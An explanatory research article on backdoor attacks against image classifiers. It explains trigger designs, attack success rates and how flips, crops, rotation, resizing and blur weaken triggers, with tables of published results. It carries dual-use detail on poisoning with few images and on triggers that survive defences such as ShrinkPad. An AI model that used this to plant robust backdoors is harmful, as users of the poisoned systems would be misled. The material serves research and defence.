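# Do image backdoors survive flipping, rotation, cropping, resizing and blurring, and what success rate counts as robust?

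## What is an image backdoor, and how is its success measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "bird", "truck" or "stop sign". It learns to do this by training on many labeled pictures. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with that training so that the model behaves normally on ordinary pictures but returns a label the attacker chose, called the target class, whenever a picture contains a certain mark, called the trigger. Software often crops, resizes, flips or blurs pictures before they reach a classifier, and these changes can disable a trigger.

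Many of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Suppose an attacker picks 75 of the training pictures, none of them of deer, pastes a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white square into the bottom right corner of each, and relabels them all as "deer". Somebody else then trains a classifier on all 50,000 training pictures. The 75 altered pictures show trucks, cats and ships and have little in common except the square, so the easiest way for the model to fit their labels is to treat the square as a sign of deer. After training, the model still classifies a clean picture of a truck as "truck", but it classifies the same picture as "deer" if the square is in the corner. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that 75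 altered pictures were enough for a very effective attack.

### What the attacker controls

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first paper to describe the attacker and the victim. A user who lacks the computing power to train a classifier hands the job to an outside trainer. The user chooses the architecture (the layout of the network) and gets back only its parameters (the numbers set during training). Not fully trusting the trainer, the user tests the model on pictures the trainer has never seen and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches some minimum. A malicious trainer must therefore reach that minimum while also making the model misclassify pictures that contain the trigger. The trainer may do anything during training, including setting the parameters by hand.

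Gu and colleagues tried this with a single bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit, for all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit. On clean digits, the backdoored model's error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model trained without the backdoor. On digits with the trigger, it failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09 percent of the time. The user's held-out pictures contain no triggers, so the backdoored model passes the accuracy check.

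*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the existing training data and can only add a few pictures to that data. In a face recognition system trained on around 600,000 photographs, adding about 50 pictures made more than 90 percent of triggered faces pass as the target person. The difference between the two attackers matters here because only the one who runs the training also decides what happens to the triggered pictures during it.

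### Three early triggers

Later experiments reuse three designs again and again. All three are static triggers, meaning that the pattern has the same appearance and position in every picture. The first two fit one formula. If $x$ is the original picture, $k$ the trigger pattern and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, the triggered picture is

$$S(x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,k.$$

For the BadNets patch, $\alpha$ is 1 inside a small square and 0 everywhere else: the pattern simply replaces the pixels beneath it.

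Chen and colleagues' Blended overlay uses one value of $\alpha$ across the whole picture, so a second image shows faintly through the first. They used a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise as the second image. The attacker can keep $\alpha$ low in the training pictures, where a person might notice the overlay, and raise it when using the backdoor, because success rises with $\alpha$. With 115 poisoned pictures, the model classified more than 80 percent of triggered faces as the target. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) also tests a "Blended Attack", but its trigger is a 3-by-3 square at 20 percent opacity, not a full overlay. Cropping or shifting therefore affects the two patterns very differently.

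Turner and colleagues designed the label-consistent attack to avoid a weakness that the other two share. A truck labelled "deer" is plainly wrong, and anyone who looks through the data may remove it. Putting the patch only on correctly labelled deer fails because the model can recognise the deer without the patch, so training does little to make the model rely on it. Even when a quarter of the target class was poisoned this way, the attack's success rate exceeded 50 percent for only one of the ten classes.

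Turner and colleagues first made the deer harder to recognise. One method uses an image-generating network to shift each picture part of the way towards another class. The other adds an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels computed to make a separately trained model fail. Either way, the picture still looks like a deer to a person and its label is still true, but the patch is now the more dependable clue for the model. With the second method and 75 poisoned pictures, the model classified more than half of the triggered test pictures as the target class for five of the ten possible targets. Turner and colleagues also made a version with the pattern in all four corners because of flips and crops.

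### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of test pictures without a trigger that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. In the form that both Turner and colleagues and Li and colleagues use, with $f$ for the model, $y$ for a picture's true label and $t$ for the target class,

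$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[\,f(S(x)) = t \;\middle|\; y \neq t\,\right].$$

The condition after the bar excludes pictures that already belong to the target class. If that class is "deer", a picture of a deer with a square in its corner that is classified as "deer" is no evidence of a backdoor, because it would have been classified that way without the square.

Suppose the target is "deer" and the model is tested on the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 pictures in each class. If the model labels 9,200 of the 10,000 pictures correctly without triggers, its clean accuracy is 92 percent. The tester then sets aside the 1,000 deer, stamps the square on the other 9,000 pictures and runs them through the model. If the model labels 8,730 of them "deer", the ASR is 8,730 / 9,000, or 97 percent.

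Some papers include images from the target class when calculating ASR. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) does this to keep the denominator the same whichever class is the target, and notes that the difference is small when ASR is close to 100 percent. The formula in a recent survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), doesn't exclude them either. In the example, if 990 of the stamped deer are also classified as "deer", including them raises the ASR only from 97 to 97.2 percent.

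Including pictures from the target class inflates the ASR when the trigger has stopped working. A model that ignores the square completely and has 92 percent accuracy in every class gets 720 of the 9,000 non-deer pictures wrong. If those errors fall evenly on the nine wrong labels, 80 of them land on "deer", which gives an ASR of 0.9 percent. If the deer pictures are included, the 920 that the model correctly recognises also count as successes, and the ASR becomes 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10 percent. That is about eleven times as high, although the trigger still has no effect. Experiments with flips and crops often produce low values like these, so the definition is worth checking before comparing two papers.

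A third measure is the poisoning rate, the share of training pictures that carry the trigger; 75 out of 50,000 is 0.15 percent. Some authors count against the target class alone, which makes the rate ten times higher on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues used 25 percent of the whole training set for their BadNets patch and 20 percent for their Blended one, far more than an attacker needs today. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached an ASR of 95.72 percent on CIFAR-10 with 20 correctly labelled pictures, a rate of 0.04 percent, using a faint checkerboard that changes no pixel value by more than 10 steps out of 255. Tests of a trigger learned from a quarter of the training set may be a poor guide to how well one learned from 20 pictures survives transformations.

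### The base rate

The 0.9 percent in the example above is a base rate: the ASR that remains when the trigger has no effect at all. It is never quite zero, because any imperfect model sends some of its wrong answers to the target class by accident. If the model's accuracy on the non-target pictures is $a$, there are $K$ classes, and errors fall evenly on the wrong labels, the base rate is

$$\frac{1-a}{K-1}.$$

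This formula should use the model's accuracy on the pictures as it receives them, because heavy blur can ruin accuracy along with the trigger. If a ten-class model is right only 40 percent of the time and its errors are spread evenly across the nine wrong labels, it will assign 6.7 percent of pictures to the target label even without a backdoor. With 43 classes, the figure would be 1.4 percent.

The formula works well for mild transformations. When Li and colleagues flipped their test images left to right, clean accuracy was 91.0 percent, for which the formula predicts a base rate of 1.0 percent. The measured ASR for the BadNets patch was 1.1 percent, close enough to the base rate that it shows no sign of the backdoor.

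The assumption of even errors is weak. A blurred horse probably looks more like a deer than a ship, and if all the errors of the 40-percent model fell on the target class, the base rate would be 60 percent. The trigger can also push pictures towards the target class without any poisoning. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for patches that fool a normally trained network and found one, covering about 1 percent of the picture, that sent 93.82 percent of 50,000 test pictures to a single class. An arbitrary black-and-white square is unlikely to have a similar effect, but if an attacker has optimised the trigger, a high ASR alone does not prove that poisoning caused the misclassifications.

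A direct check is to train a second model on clean data and run the same triggered pictures through it. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) did this for text classifiers and proposed reporting the difference between the two success rates. For a simple inserted-word trigger, the success rate was about 9 percent on the clean model and 100 percent on the poisoned one. When the trigger was rewriting hate speech in the style of poetry, the rate was already 88.55 percent on the clean model and 90.04 percent on the poisoned one, so the backdoor contributed about 1.5 percentage points. Rewriting a sentence can change its meaning, and a small patch is less likely to do that to a photograph. The control still works for images if the clean model gets pictures with the same trigger and the same blur or crop.

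### Image sizes, pre-processing and augmentation

Two other collections often appear alongside CIFAR-10. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains more than 50,000 pictures in 43 classes of unequal size, according to Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011). Its official page, *GTSRB dataset*, says the pictures range from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels and are not always square. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually with 1,000 classes, and the models that Tao and colleagues describe use its pictures at 224 by 224 pixels. Picture size matters because a four-pixel shift is an eighth of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture but less than a fiftieth of the width of an ImageNet one. Similarly, a 3-by-3-pixel patch covers nearly 1 percent of a CIFAR-10 picture and about 0.02 percent of an ImageNet one.

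A classifier with a fixed input size cannot take traffic sign images that vary in size, so they have to be resized first. Resizing is a form of pre-processing, a transformation that the user applies to an image at test time, before the model classifies it. The attacker has already added the trigger by then, so the transformation also applies to the trigger. Li and colleagues call the ASR measured after such a step the attack's transformation robustness, and researchers set their cut-offs for a robust attack on this number.

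Augmentation applies many of the same operations during training, when the software shows the model randomly flipped or cropped copies of each picture so that it learns to recognise objects in any position. Its effect on a backdoor depends on whether the trigger is added before or after these random changes. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the attacker supplies pictures that already contain the trigger, so the victim's random flips and 2-pixel crops alter the trigger along with the picture. This made their one-corner trigger essentially ineffective, so they designed a version with a pattern in all four corners, which worked better with augmentation than without it.

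For their standard attacks, Li and colleagues padded and randomly cropped the clean pictures before stamping on the trigger square, so the square was in exactly the same place in every poisoned picture. A paper can therefore truthfully report training with augmentation even though the trigger never moved during training. Li and colleagues also trained strengthened versions of the same attacks, in which they randomly flipped, shrank and padded the poisoned pictures after adding the trigger.

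## What do flipping, rotation, cropping, resizing and blurring do to a trigger?

Flipping, rotating or cropping a picture moves the trigger or cuts it off, resizing changes its size, and blurring smears it. The model learned the trigger as it looked in the training pictures, so how well the backdoor still works depends on how much the altered trigger differs from that version and how much difference the model tolerates.

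### Location and appearance

Li and colleagues describe a trigger by its location and appearance, using the smallest box that covers every pixel the trigger changes. The location is the position of the box's bottom-right pixel, and the appearance is the colours inside the box and their arrangement. This works best for patches. An overlay like the Hello Kitty cartoon fills the whole picture, so its box cannot move, and shifting or mirroring the cartoon counts as a change of appearance.

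Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3 black-and-grey square always in the bottom right corner, then stamped the same square at other positions on the test pictures. Moving it by 2 or 3 pixels, less than a tenth of the picture's width, cut the ASR from 100 percent to below 50 percent.

*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) reports an even sharper drop. The trigger was a small butterfly, placed in the bottom left corner of 150 training pictures of deer labelled "horse". With the butterfly in the same corner at test time, the model classified 99.7 percent of deer as horses. This fell to 47.8 percent when the butterfly was one pixel higher, 14.4 percent when it was one pixel further right, and 4.1 percent when it was at random positions. When the butterfly's position varied across the training pictures, the attack worked on 98 percent of deer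 with the butterfly at a random position. The dependence on location therefore comes from how the attacker placed the trigger in the training data.

This dependence is a little surprising because these convolutional networks slide the same small filters over the whole picture, so they ought to detect a butterfly anywhere. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of trigger designs, notes that such networks nevertheless use absolute position in some cases. A likely reason is that the later layers can combine the filters' outputs differently for different parts of the picture, and training with a trigger that never moves doesn't teach them to ignore position.

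To test appearance, Li and colleagues kept the square in place and changed its grey pixels from the training value of 128 to other values between 0 and 255. The ASR fell steeply when the pixels were darker but didn't change when they were brighter. Random noise left the ASR of a black-and-white square at 100 percent, even when it was strong enough to cut clean accuracy from 94.1 to 36.4 percent. Moderate shifts in hue, contrast, brightness and saturation didn't lower the ASR either. Distorting the trigger seems to lower the ASR much less than making the trigger fainter.

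A crop can also remove part of a trigger. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* tested this with nine attacks whose triggers had appeared at varying positions in training, which largely rules out location as a cause of failure. Success rates were 84 to 99.3 percent with the complete pattern, 40 to 96 percent when the outer part was cut away to leave 64 percent of it, and 20.7 to 73.2 percent when 36 percent was left. How much of the pattern must remain evidently varies a lot from one pattern to another.

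Li and colleagues write transformation robustness as the earlier formula for ASR with the transformation, $T$, added:

$$R_T(S) = \Pr\left[\,f(T(S(x))) = t \;\middle|\; y \neq t\,\right].$$

$T$ can be a chain of steps, such as a flip followed by a crop. If part of a step is random, such as the position of the crop, the measured rate also averages over that randomness. Rotations by 5 and 15 degrees are different transformations, and the same attack can have a high $R_T$ for one and a low $R_T$ for the other.

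### One patch through each operation

A 3-by-3 patch in the bottom right corner of a 32-by-32 picture occupies rows 29 to 31 and columns 29 to 31, counting from 0.

A left-right flip moves column $c$ to column $31-c$. The patch ends up in columns 0 to 2, 29 pixels from where it started, which is about ten times the distance that halved the ASR in the heatmap. The flip also mirrors the pattern inside the patch, which changes its appearance unless the pattern is symmetrical.

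A central 28-by-28 crop keeps rows and columns 2 to 29, which leaves only one of the patch's nine pixels, the one at row 29, column 29. If the software enlarges the crop back to 32 by 32, this pixel ends up in the bottom right corner and becomes about 1.1 pixels across.

Random crops are less predictable. In training, Li and colleagues added a 4-pixel border on every side and cut out a random 32-by-32 window. If a user did the same to a triggered test picture, 32 of the 81 possible windows would remove the patch completely, 24 would cut off part of it, and 25 would keep it whole. Only one of those 25 would leave it in its original position.

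For a rotation, what counts is the distance from the middle of the picture. The patch's centre is 14.5 pixels to the right of the middle and 14.5 pixels below it, so it is 20.5 pixels away at an angle of 45 degrees. Rotating by $\theta$ towards the bottom edge moves it to

$$\bigl(20.5\cos(45^\circ+\theta),\; 20.5\sin(45^\circ+\theta)\bigr),$$

measured rightwards and downwards from the middle. At 15 degrees this is 10.3 pixels to the right and 17.8 pixels down. The picture extends only 16 pixels from its middle, so the patch's centre is outside the frame and all but a sliver of the patch is gone. Rotating the other way pushes it out through the right-hand edge instead. The centre leaves the frame at a little over 6 degrees, and even 5 degrees shifts it by 1.8 pixels and tilts the pattern.

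A corner is the worst place for a patch under rotation. A patch 5 pixels from the middle would move by only 1.3 pixels at 15 degrees. Some software enlarges the frame to fit the whole rotated picture, then shrinks the result to the original size. The corner patch then stays in the picture, but it is about 2.4 pixels wide and 6 pixels out of place.

Resizing the whole picture keeps the patch in the same relative position. Enlarging a 32-pixel picture to 224 pixels turns a 3-pixel square patch into a 21-pixel square, which makes no difference if the training pictures were enlarged the same way. Shrinking harms the trigger more because it discards detail. If the software reduces a 224-by-224 picture to 32 by 32 by averaging each 7-by-7 block into one pixel, a 3-by-3 patch in the corner fills 9 of the 49 pixels in its block. The patch then contributes only 18 percent of the value of a single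 pixel, so the trigger becomes faint as well as small.

ShrinkPad, a defence proposed by Li and colleagues, combines resizing with a shift. It shrinks the picture by a few pixels, then pads it back to full size with black at a random offset. Shrinking from 32 to 28 pixels reduces the patch from 3 pixels to about 2.6. The smaller picture can then sit in 25 positions (five horizontal by five vertical), and only one puts the patch's corner back in place. In 21 of them, the corner is off by 2 or more pixels in at least one direction. Going by the heatmap, the shift alone should often disable the patch.

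A full overlay loses much less of its area than the patch does. The central crop that removes eight of the patch's nine pixels keeps 77 percent of the overlay, and the 15-degree rotation keeps 90 percent. But the remaining part is misaligned with the overlay the model learned, so these percentages alone don't predict the ASR.

### How blurring removes fine patterns

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. One small version gives the pixel a weight of ½ and the neighbour on each side a weight of ¼, first along the rows and then along the columns. (Rotation and resizing also blur a picture slightly, because the new pixels usually fall between the old ones and the software has to average.)

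The effect is easiest to calculate if one thinks of a row of pixels as a sum of waves, some rising and falling within a few pixels and others stretching across the picture. Let $\omega$ be the angle by which a wave advances from one pixel to the next, so that its wavelength is $2\pi/\omega$ pixels. Applying the blur to a wave gives

$$\tfrac14\cos(\omega(n-1)) + \tfrac12\cos(\omega n) + \tfrac14\cos(\omega(n+1)) = \frac{1+\cos\omega}{2}\,\cos(\omega n).$$

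Blurring weakens the wave, multiplying its amplitude by $(1+\cos\omega)/2$, but doesn't change its position or wavelength. A pattern that varies both across and down the picture is blurred in both directions, so the factor applies once for each.

| Wavelength in pixels | Contrast left in stripes | Contrast left in a pattern that varies both ways |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% |
| 8 | 85% | 73% |
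| 16 | 96% | 93% |

The blur completely removes a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels, but a wave that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 96 percent of its contrast. It can therefore erase a fine trigger and leave the objects in the image recognisable. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, point out that long waves carry most of an image's meaning, while short waves carry fine detail and noise, so they built their trigger from long waves. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) reports that existing triggers tend to leave traces in the short waves.

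*Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains that a 3-by-3 trigger contains a wide range of wavelengths because it is concentrated in a small area. A blur removes the short wavelengths and leaves a smudge whose appearance depends on the pattern. Away from the picture's edge, a row of three white pixels on black, with values 1, 1, 1, becomes 0.75, 1, 0.75, which is softer but still clearly a bright spot. A row of white, black, white, with values 1, 0, 1, becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, so the pattern is lost and only a grey bar remains.

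The checkerboard trigger of Yang and colleagues allows a cleaner test, because it consists entirely of the shortest possible wave. They blurred triggered pictures with a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter, whose weights follow a bell curve of width sigma. At a sigma of 0.5, the weights in each direction are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, which leaves 33 percent of the checkerboard's contrast. A sigma of 1 leaves only 1 percent. A sigma of 2 leaves 8 percent, because the three weights are then nearly equal and an alternating pattern doesn't quite cancel.

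On CIFAR-10, the measured ASR was 95.72 percent without blur, 95.97 percent at a sigma of 0.5, and close to zero at 1 and 2. The calculation correctly predicts where the attack fails, but not that a third of the contrast would work as well as all of it. One possible explanation is that the blur weakens the picture's own fine detail by the same factor, so the checkerboard stands out from it as much as before. A coarser checkerboard of 2-by-2 blocks held up better against the stronger blurs, although Yang and colleagues also used five times as many poisoned pictures for that test.

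### Why a faint trigger can fail

Shrinking or blurring a picture often weakens the trigger without removing it. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, measured the effect of changing a trigger's strength between training and testing. For a square patch, they trained one model at each of nine opacities, from 0.2 to 1.0, and tested every model with the patch at all nine. The table shows part of their CIFAR-10 heatmap, where 5 percent of the training pictures carried the patch.

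| Opacity in training | ASR at test opacity 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.72% | 99.82% | 99.98% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 10.25% | 15.68% | 46.49% | 84.39% | 97.01% | 99.98% |

The model trained on the faint patch responds to every stronger version, while the one trained on the solid patch withstands only some fading. Its ASR drops below half at an opacity of 0.5 and reaches 10.25 percent at 0.3. In these heatmaps, an ASR of about 10 percent means the trigger has no effect, probably because the test pictures include those from the target class.

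Overlays behave the same way. A model trained with the Hello Kitty overlay at 30 percent opacity assigned 14.42 percent of pictures to the target class when the test overlay was at 15 percent. A model trained at 10 percent opacity and tested at 30 percent assigned 99.98 percent to the target class.

The grey square that worked when brighter and failed when darker fits this pattern, and so does the checkerboard. Yang and colleagues trained on 20 pictures with a checkerboard that changed each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255. The ASR was 37.47 percent when they tested at the same strength and 95.92 percent when they raised it to 10 steps without retraining.

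To find the cause, Lin and colleagues identified the neurons responsible for the backdoor and compared their activity on clean and triggered pictures. The stronger the trigger in the test picture, the further the activity moved from its normal range. After training on a stronger trigger, the clean and triggered ranges were harder to tell apart. Training seems to set a threshold that only a nearly solid patch can reach if the model has learned only solid patches. Training on faint patches seems to lower that threshold.

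This has a lower limit. At a training opacity of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 model hardly learned the patch, and its ASR stayed below 26 percent even when the test patch was solid. According to *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021), a trigger of larger magnitude is easier for a network to learn and survives some blurring filters, but people and defences are more likely to detect it.

Enlarging a patch can also weaken it. Lin and colleagues trained a model on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, using a picture of a bomb 8 pixels wide as the trigger. The ASR fell from 99.79 percent at that size to 34.11 percent when the bomb was 24 pixels wide, not far above the level for a trigger with no effect. They attribute the drop to the small overlap between the two versions of the patch. Modest shrinking did less harm. A CIFAR-10 model trained with a 10-pixel bomb had an ASR of 97.78 percent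 at full size, 94.55 percent at 8 pixels and 16.42 percent at 5 pixels. ShrinkPad by 4 pixels reduces a patch's width by only an eighth, so most of its effect probably comes from moving the patch.

These heatmaps are at best a rough guide to blurring, because Lin and colleagues faded only the trigger, whereas a blur weakens the whole picture. A solid patch at 30 percent opacity failed completely, but the checkerboard worked as well at a third of its contrast as at full contrast. The two experiments also used different patterns and different numbers of poisoned pictures, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results is due to the blur.

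## How much attack success survives each transformation?

In 2020, Li and colleagues applied a left-right flip and ShrinkPad to three attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results for VGG-19, a convolutional network. Each cell shows the ASR, with the clean accuracy under the same transformation in brackets. The number after "ShrinkPad" is how many pixels the image shrinks by. For ShrinkPad-2, they published only the ASR.

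| Trigger | None | Flip | ShrinkPad-2 | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% (91.9%) | 1.1% (91.0%) | 22.7% | 1.6% (87.6%) |
| Blended square | 100% (91.5%) | 0.9% (91.1%) | 40.8% | 1.8% (88.3%) |
| Label-consistent pattern | 95.6% (91.3%) | 95.7% (90.5%) | 67.1% | 3.7% (87.5%) |

### Flipping

The flip lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point and completely disables the BadNets and Blended triggers. The label-consistent trigger survives because it is symmetrical, so the flip leaves the same pattern in the same place.

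Flipping can also defeat a trigger that fills the picture. Li and colleagues tried a universal adversarial perturbation as the trigger, which is a single pattern computed to fool a clean model on most pictures. Flipping cut its ASR from 100 to 3.6 percent, with clean accuracy at 88.9 percent.

Some later attacks lose less. Hou, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm*, compared their own attack with three others on CIFAR-10. Input-Aware makes a different pattern for each picture, WaNet bends the picture slightly, and One-to-N changes the pixels of a small square in the corner. The table shows the ASR after each operation. Hou and colleagues give no clean accuracy for the transformed pictures, so the cost to the user is unknown. (JPEG is the common compression format, which discards fine detail, and a lower quality number means more compression.)

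| Attack | None | Flip | Rotation | Shrink and pad | Crop and resize | Blur | JPEG 75 | JPEG 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-Aware | 99.3% | 74.3% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 81.7% | 70.6% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| WaNet | 99.9% | 76.3% | 17.2% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 12.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| One-to-N | 87.4% | 57.9% | 51.7% | 12.9% | 87.6% | 80.6% | 68.3% | 57.7% |
| M-to-N, one target | 99.8% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 96.5% | 85.0% | 47.4% | 44.8% |

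Flipping reduces the success of Input-Aware and WaNet by about a quarter. WaNet loses almost no success under cropping but fails under rotation, so its result on one transformation is a poor predictor of its result on another.

In *Poison Ink*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested seven attacks with VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and on 100 ImageNet classes, and flipping lowered none of the success rates by more than 0.3 percentage points. BadNets, which had dropped to 1.1 percent in the 2020 test, kept 99.98 percent on both datasets. The results differ because Zhang and colleagues trained every model on poisoned pictures that had already been randomly transformed. When Li and colleagues did the same, their flipped BadNets patch also reached 100 percent.

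### Shrinking and padding

ShrinkPad's effect depends heavily on its strength. The Blended square keeps an ASR of 40.8 percent when the picture shrinks by 2 pixels, but 1.8 percent when it shrinks by 4.

The number of possible positions explains much of this. A picture shrunk by 2 pixels fits into the frame in nine positions, and four of them put the patch's corner within one pixel of its place in training. A picture shrunk by 4 pixels fits in 25 positions, and four of them are that close. If every position is equally likely, the chance of the corner being within one pixel falls from 44 to 16 percent.

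Shrinking an image by 4 pixels probably disables a 3-by-3 patch even when the patch lands in the right place. If the patch still worked there, the one position that puts its corner back exactly would add about 4 percentage points to the ASR. The measured ASR for BadNets is 1.6 percent, barely above the base rate of 1.4 percent for a model with 87.6 percent accuracy.

The network matters as well. With ResNet-34, another convolutional network, the label-consistent attack kept 24.2 percent under ShrinkPad-2, compared with 67.1 percent on VGG-19.

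Results for this operation vary widely in later papers. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) tests ShrinkPad against ten attacks on ResNet-18, and the next table compares some of its CIFAR-10 figures with the earlier ones. SIG adds a pattern of faint stripes to the image, and Poison Ink, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, colours the edges of objects.

| Source | BadNets | Blended | SIG | WaNet | Poison Ink | Clean accuracy |
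|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2020, 4 pixels | 1.6% | 1.8% | – | – | – | 88% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 22.0% | 92.4% | 99.9% | – | 83.1% | 86–90% |
| Hou and colleagues, 2022 | – | – | – | 99.7% | – | – |
| Miah and Bi, 2026 | 49.5% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 59.2% | 53.5% | 56–74% |

The stripes of SIG either survive almost perfectly or not at all, depending on who ran the test.

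The clean accuracies in the last row are also far lower than the others. In Miah and Bi's experiments on GTSRB, the same operation cut average clean accuracy from 93 to 8 percent. At that accuracy a model misclassifies most signs, so the average ASR of 17.3 percent is hard to interpret.

### Rotation

Zhang and colleagues rotated their test pictures by 15 degrees. *Spy-Watermark* (2024) compares a new attack with ten older ones on ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ten ImageNet classes, but doesn't give the rotation angle. The table shows four attacks, again with clean accuracy in brackets. Refool's trigger imitates a reflection in glass.

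| Trigger | CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues | 100 ImageNet classes, Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, *Spy-Watermark* | GTSRB, *Spy-Watermark* | 10 ImageNet classes, *Spy-Watermark* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 77.3% (77.8%) | 6.1% (78.5%) | 33.9% (72.7%) | 14.8% (82.3%) | 40.0% (88.2%) |
| Blended | 99.0% (87.0%) | 69.7% (77.5%) | 49.3% (79.7%) | 96.3% (87.0%) | 96.0% (87.8%) |
| Refool | 93.2% (86.2%) | 92.0% (78.2%) | 19.6% (52.4%) | 25.7% (78.2%) | 29.1% (67.9%) |
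| The paper's own attack | 96.9% (87.1%) | 96.1% (78.1%) | 100% (93.0%) | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (91.2%) |

Most of these attacks had an ASR above 90 percent before the rotation. The exception is Refool in the last three columns, which started at 87.0, 62.9 and 80.0 percent. Its scores there are low partly because the backdoor was already weak before the rotation.

The 77.3 percent for BadNets on CIFAR-10 is odd, because a 15-degree rotation pushes a patch in the corner out of the frame, which fits the 6.1 percent on ImageNet. Perhaps the CIFAR-10 patch sat further in, or the model had learned something besides the patch. Li and colleagues pointed out that if an attacker shrinks and pads only the poisoned training pictures, the black border can become a trigger, so they transformed the clean training pictures too. Many programs also leave black corners when they rotate a picture, so the same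 control would be useful for rotation.

The clean accuracies in *Spy-Watermark* suggest that its comparison of attacks is uneven. On CIFAR-10, rotation lowered clean accuracy from 91.5 to 72.7 percent for the BadNets model, but only from 94.7 to 93.0 percent for the new attack's model. Clean pictures contain no trigger, so the trigger's design can't directly explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that only the new attack's model saw rotated pictures in training, which would also help its backdoor survive rotation.

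The same paper also tests random masking, which blanks out part of the picture. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 10 and 27 percent for nine of the ten older attacks, while ASR ranged from 0 percent for Blended to 100 percent for FTrojan, which hides its trigger in the image's higher frequencies. With ten classes, 13 percent accuracy is close to chance, so a model's ASR at that level may depend only on which class it predicts by default.

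### Cropping and resizing

Zhang and colleagues resized each picture after cropping it, while *Spy-Watermark* covers rescaling without a crop.

| Trigger | Crop and resize, CIFAR-10 | Crop and resize, 100 ImageNet classes | Rescaling, CIFAR-10 | Rescaling, GTSRB | Rescaling, 10 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 39.8% (81.1%) | 55.3% (75.8%) | 94.5% (84.8%) | 50.0% (96.5%) | 100% (93.2%) |
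| Blended | 74.3% (85.3%) | 89.5% (76.3%) | 66.5% (87.5%) | 99.3% (98.1%) | 100% (92.0%) |
| Refool | 93.6% (83.3%) | 92.2% (75.8%) | 85.0% (75.6%) | 58.6% (98.3%) | 80.0% (79.6%) |
| The paper's own attack | 87.5% (85.2%) | 96.1% (76.6%) | 100% (94.2%) | 100% (97.2%) | 100% (92.8%) |

Cropping reduces attack success more for the BadNets patch than for triggers that cover the whole image, as expected if the crop sometimes removes the patch. Rescaling alone leaves the patch in the same relative position, and BadNets' success rate barely drops on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On GTSRB, it falls from 92.7 to 50.0 percent, although the model still classifies clean signs almost perfectly.

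A trigger that covers the whole picture can still fail. After Zhang and colleagues cropped and resized the pictures, the attack success rate of SPM, a faint checkerboard-like pattern, dropped to 9.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 percent on ImageNet. With ten and 100 classes, a trigger with no effect would have about the same success rates if the test included pictures from the target class.

Shrinking a picture and enlarging it again is harsher than a single rescaling, because the detail lost in the first step doesn't come back. Miah and Bi shrank 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for each attack and enlarged them with a neural network that fills in plausible detail. The ASR fell to 4.0 percent for BadNets, 3.8 percent for Blended and 6.6 percent for WaNet, and the model classified 92 percent of the BadNets pictures correctly. The ASR was still 95.3 percent for SIG and 94.4 percent for LF, whose trigger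 varies smoothly across the picture.

### Blurring, filtering and compression

In *LADDER*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024) applied eight operations to eight attacks, apparently on CIFAR-10. The sizes in the table are filter window widths in pixels, and the last column gives the range of clean accuracy across the eight models.

| Operation | BadNets | FTrojan | FIBA | DUBA | Narcissus-D | BELT | HCB | LADDER | Clean accuracy |
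|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 91–93% |
| Gaussian blur, 3×3 | 15% | 6% | 94% | 6% | 4% | 6% | 18% | 95% | 61–68% |
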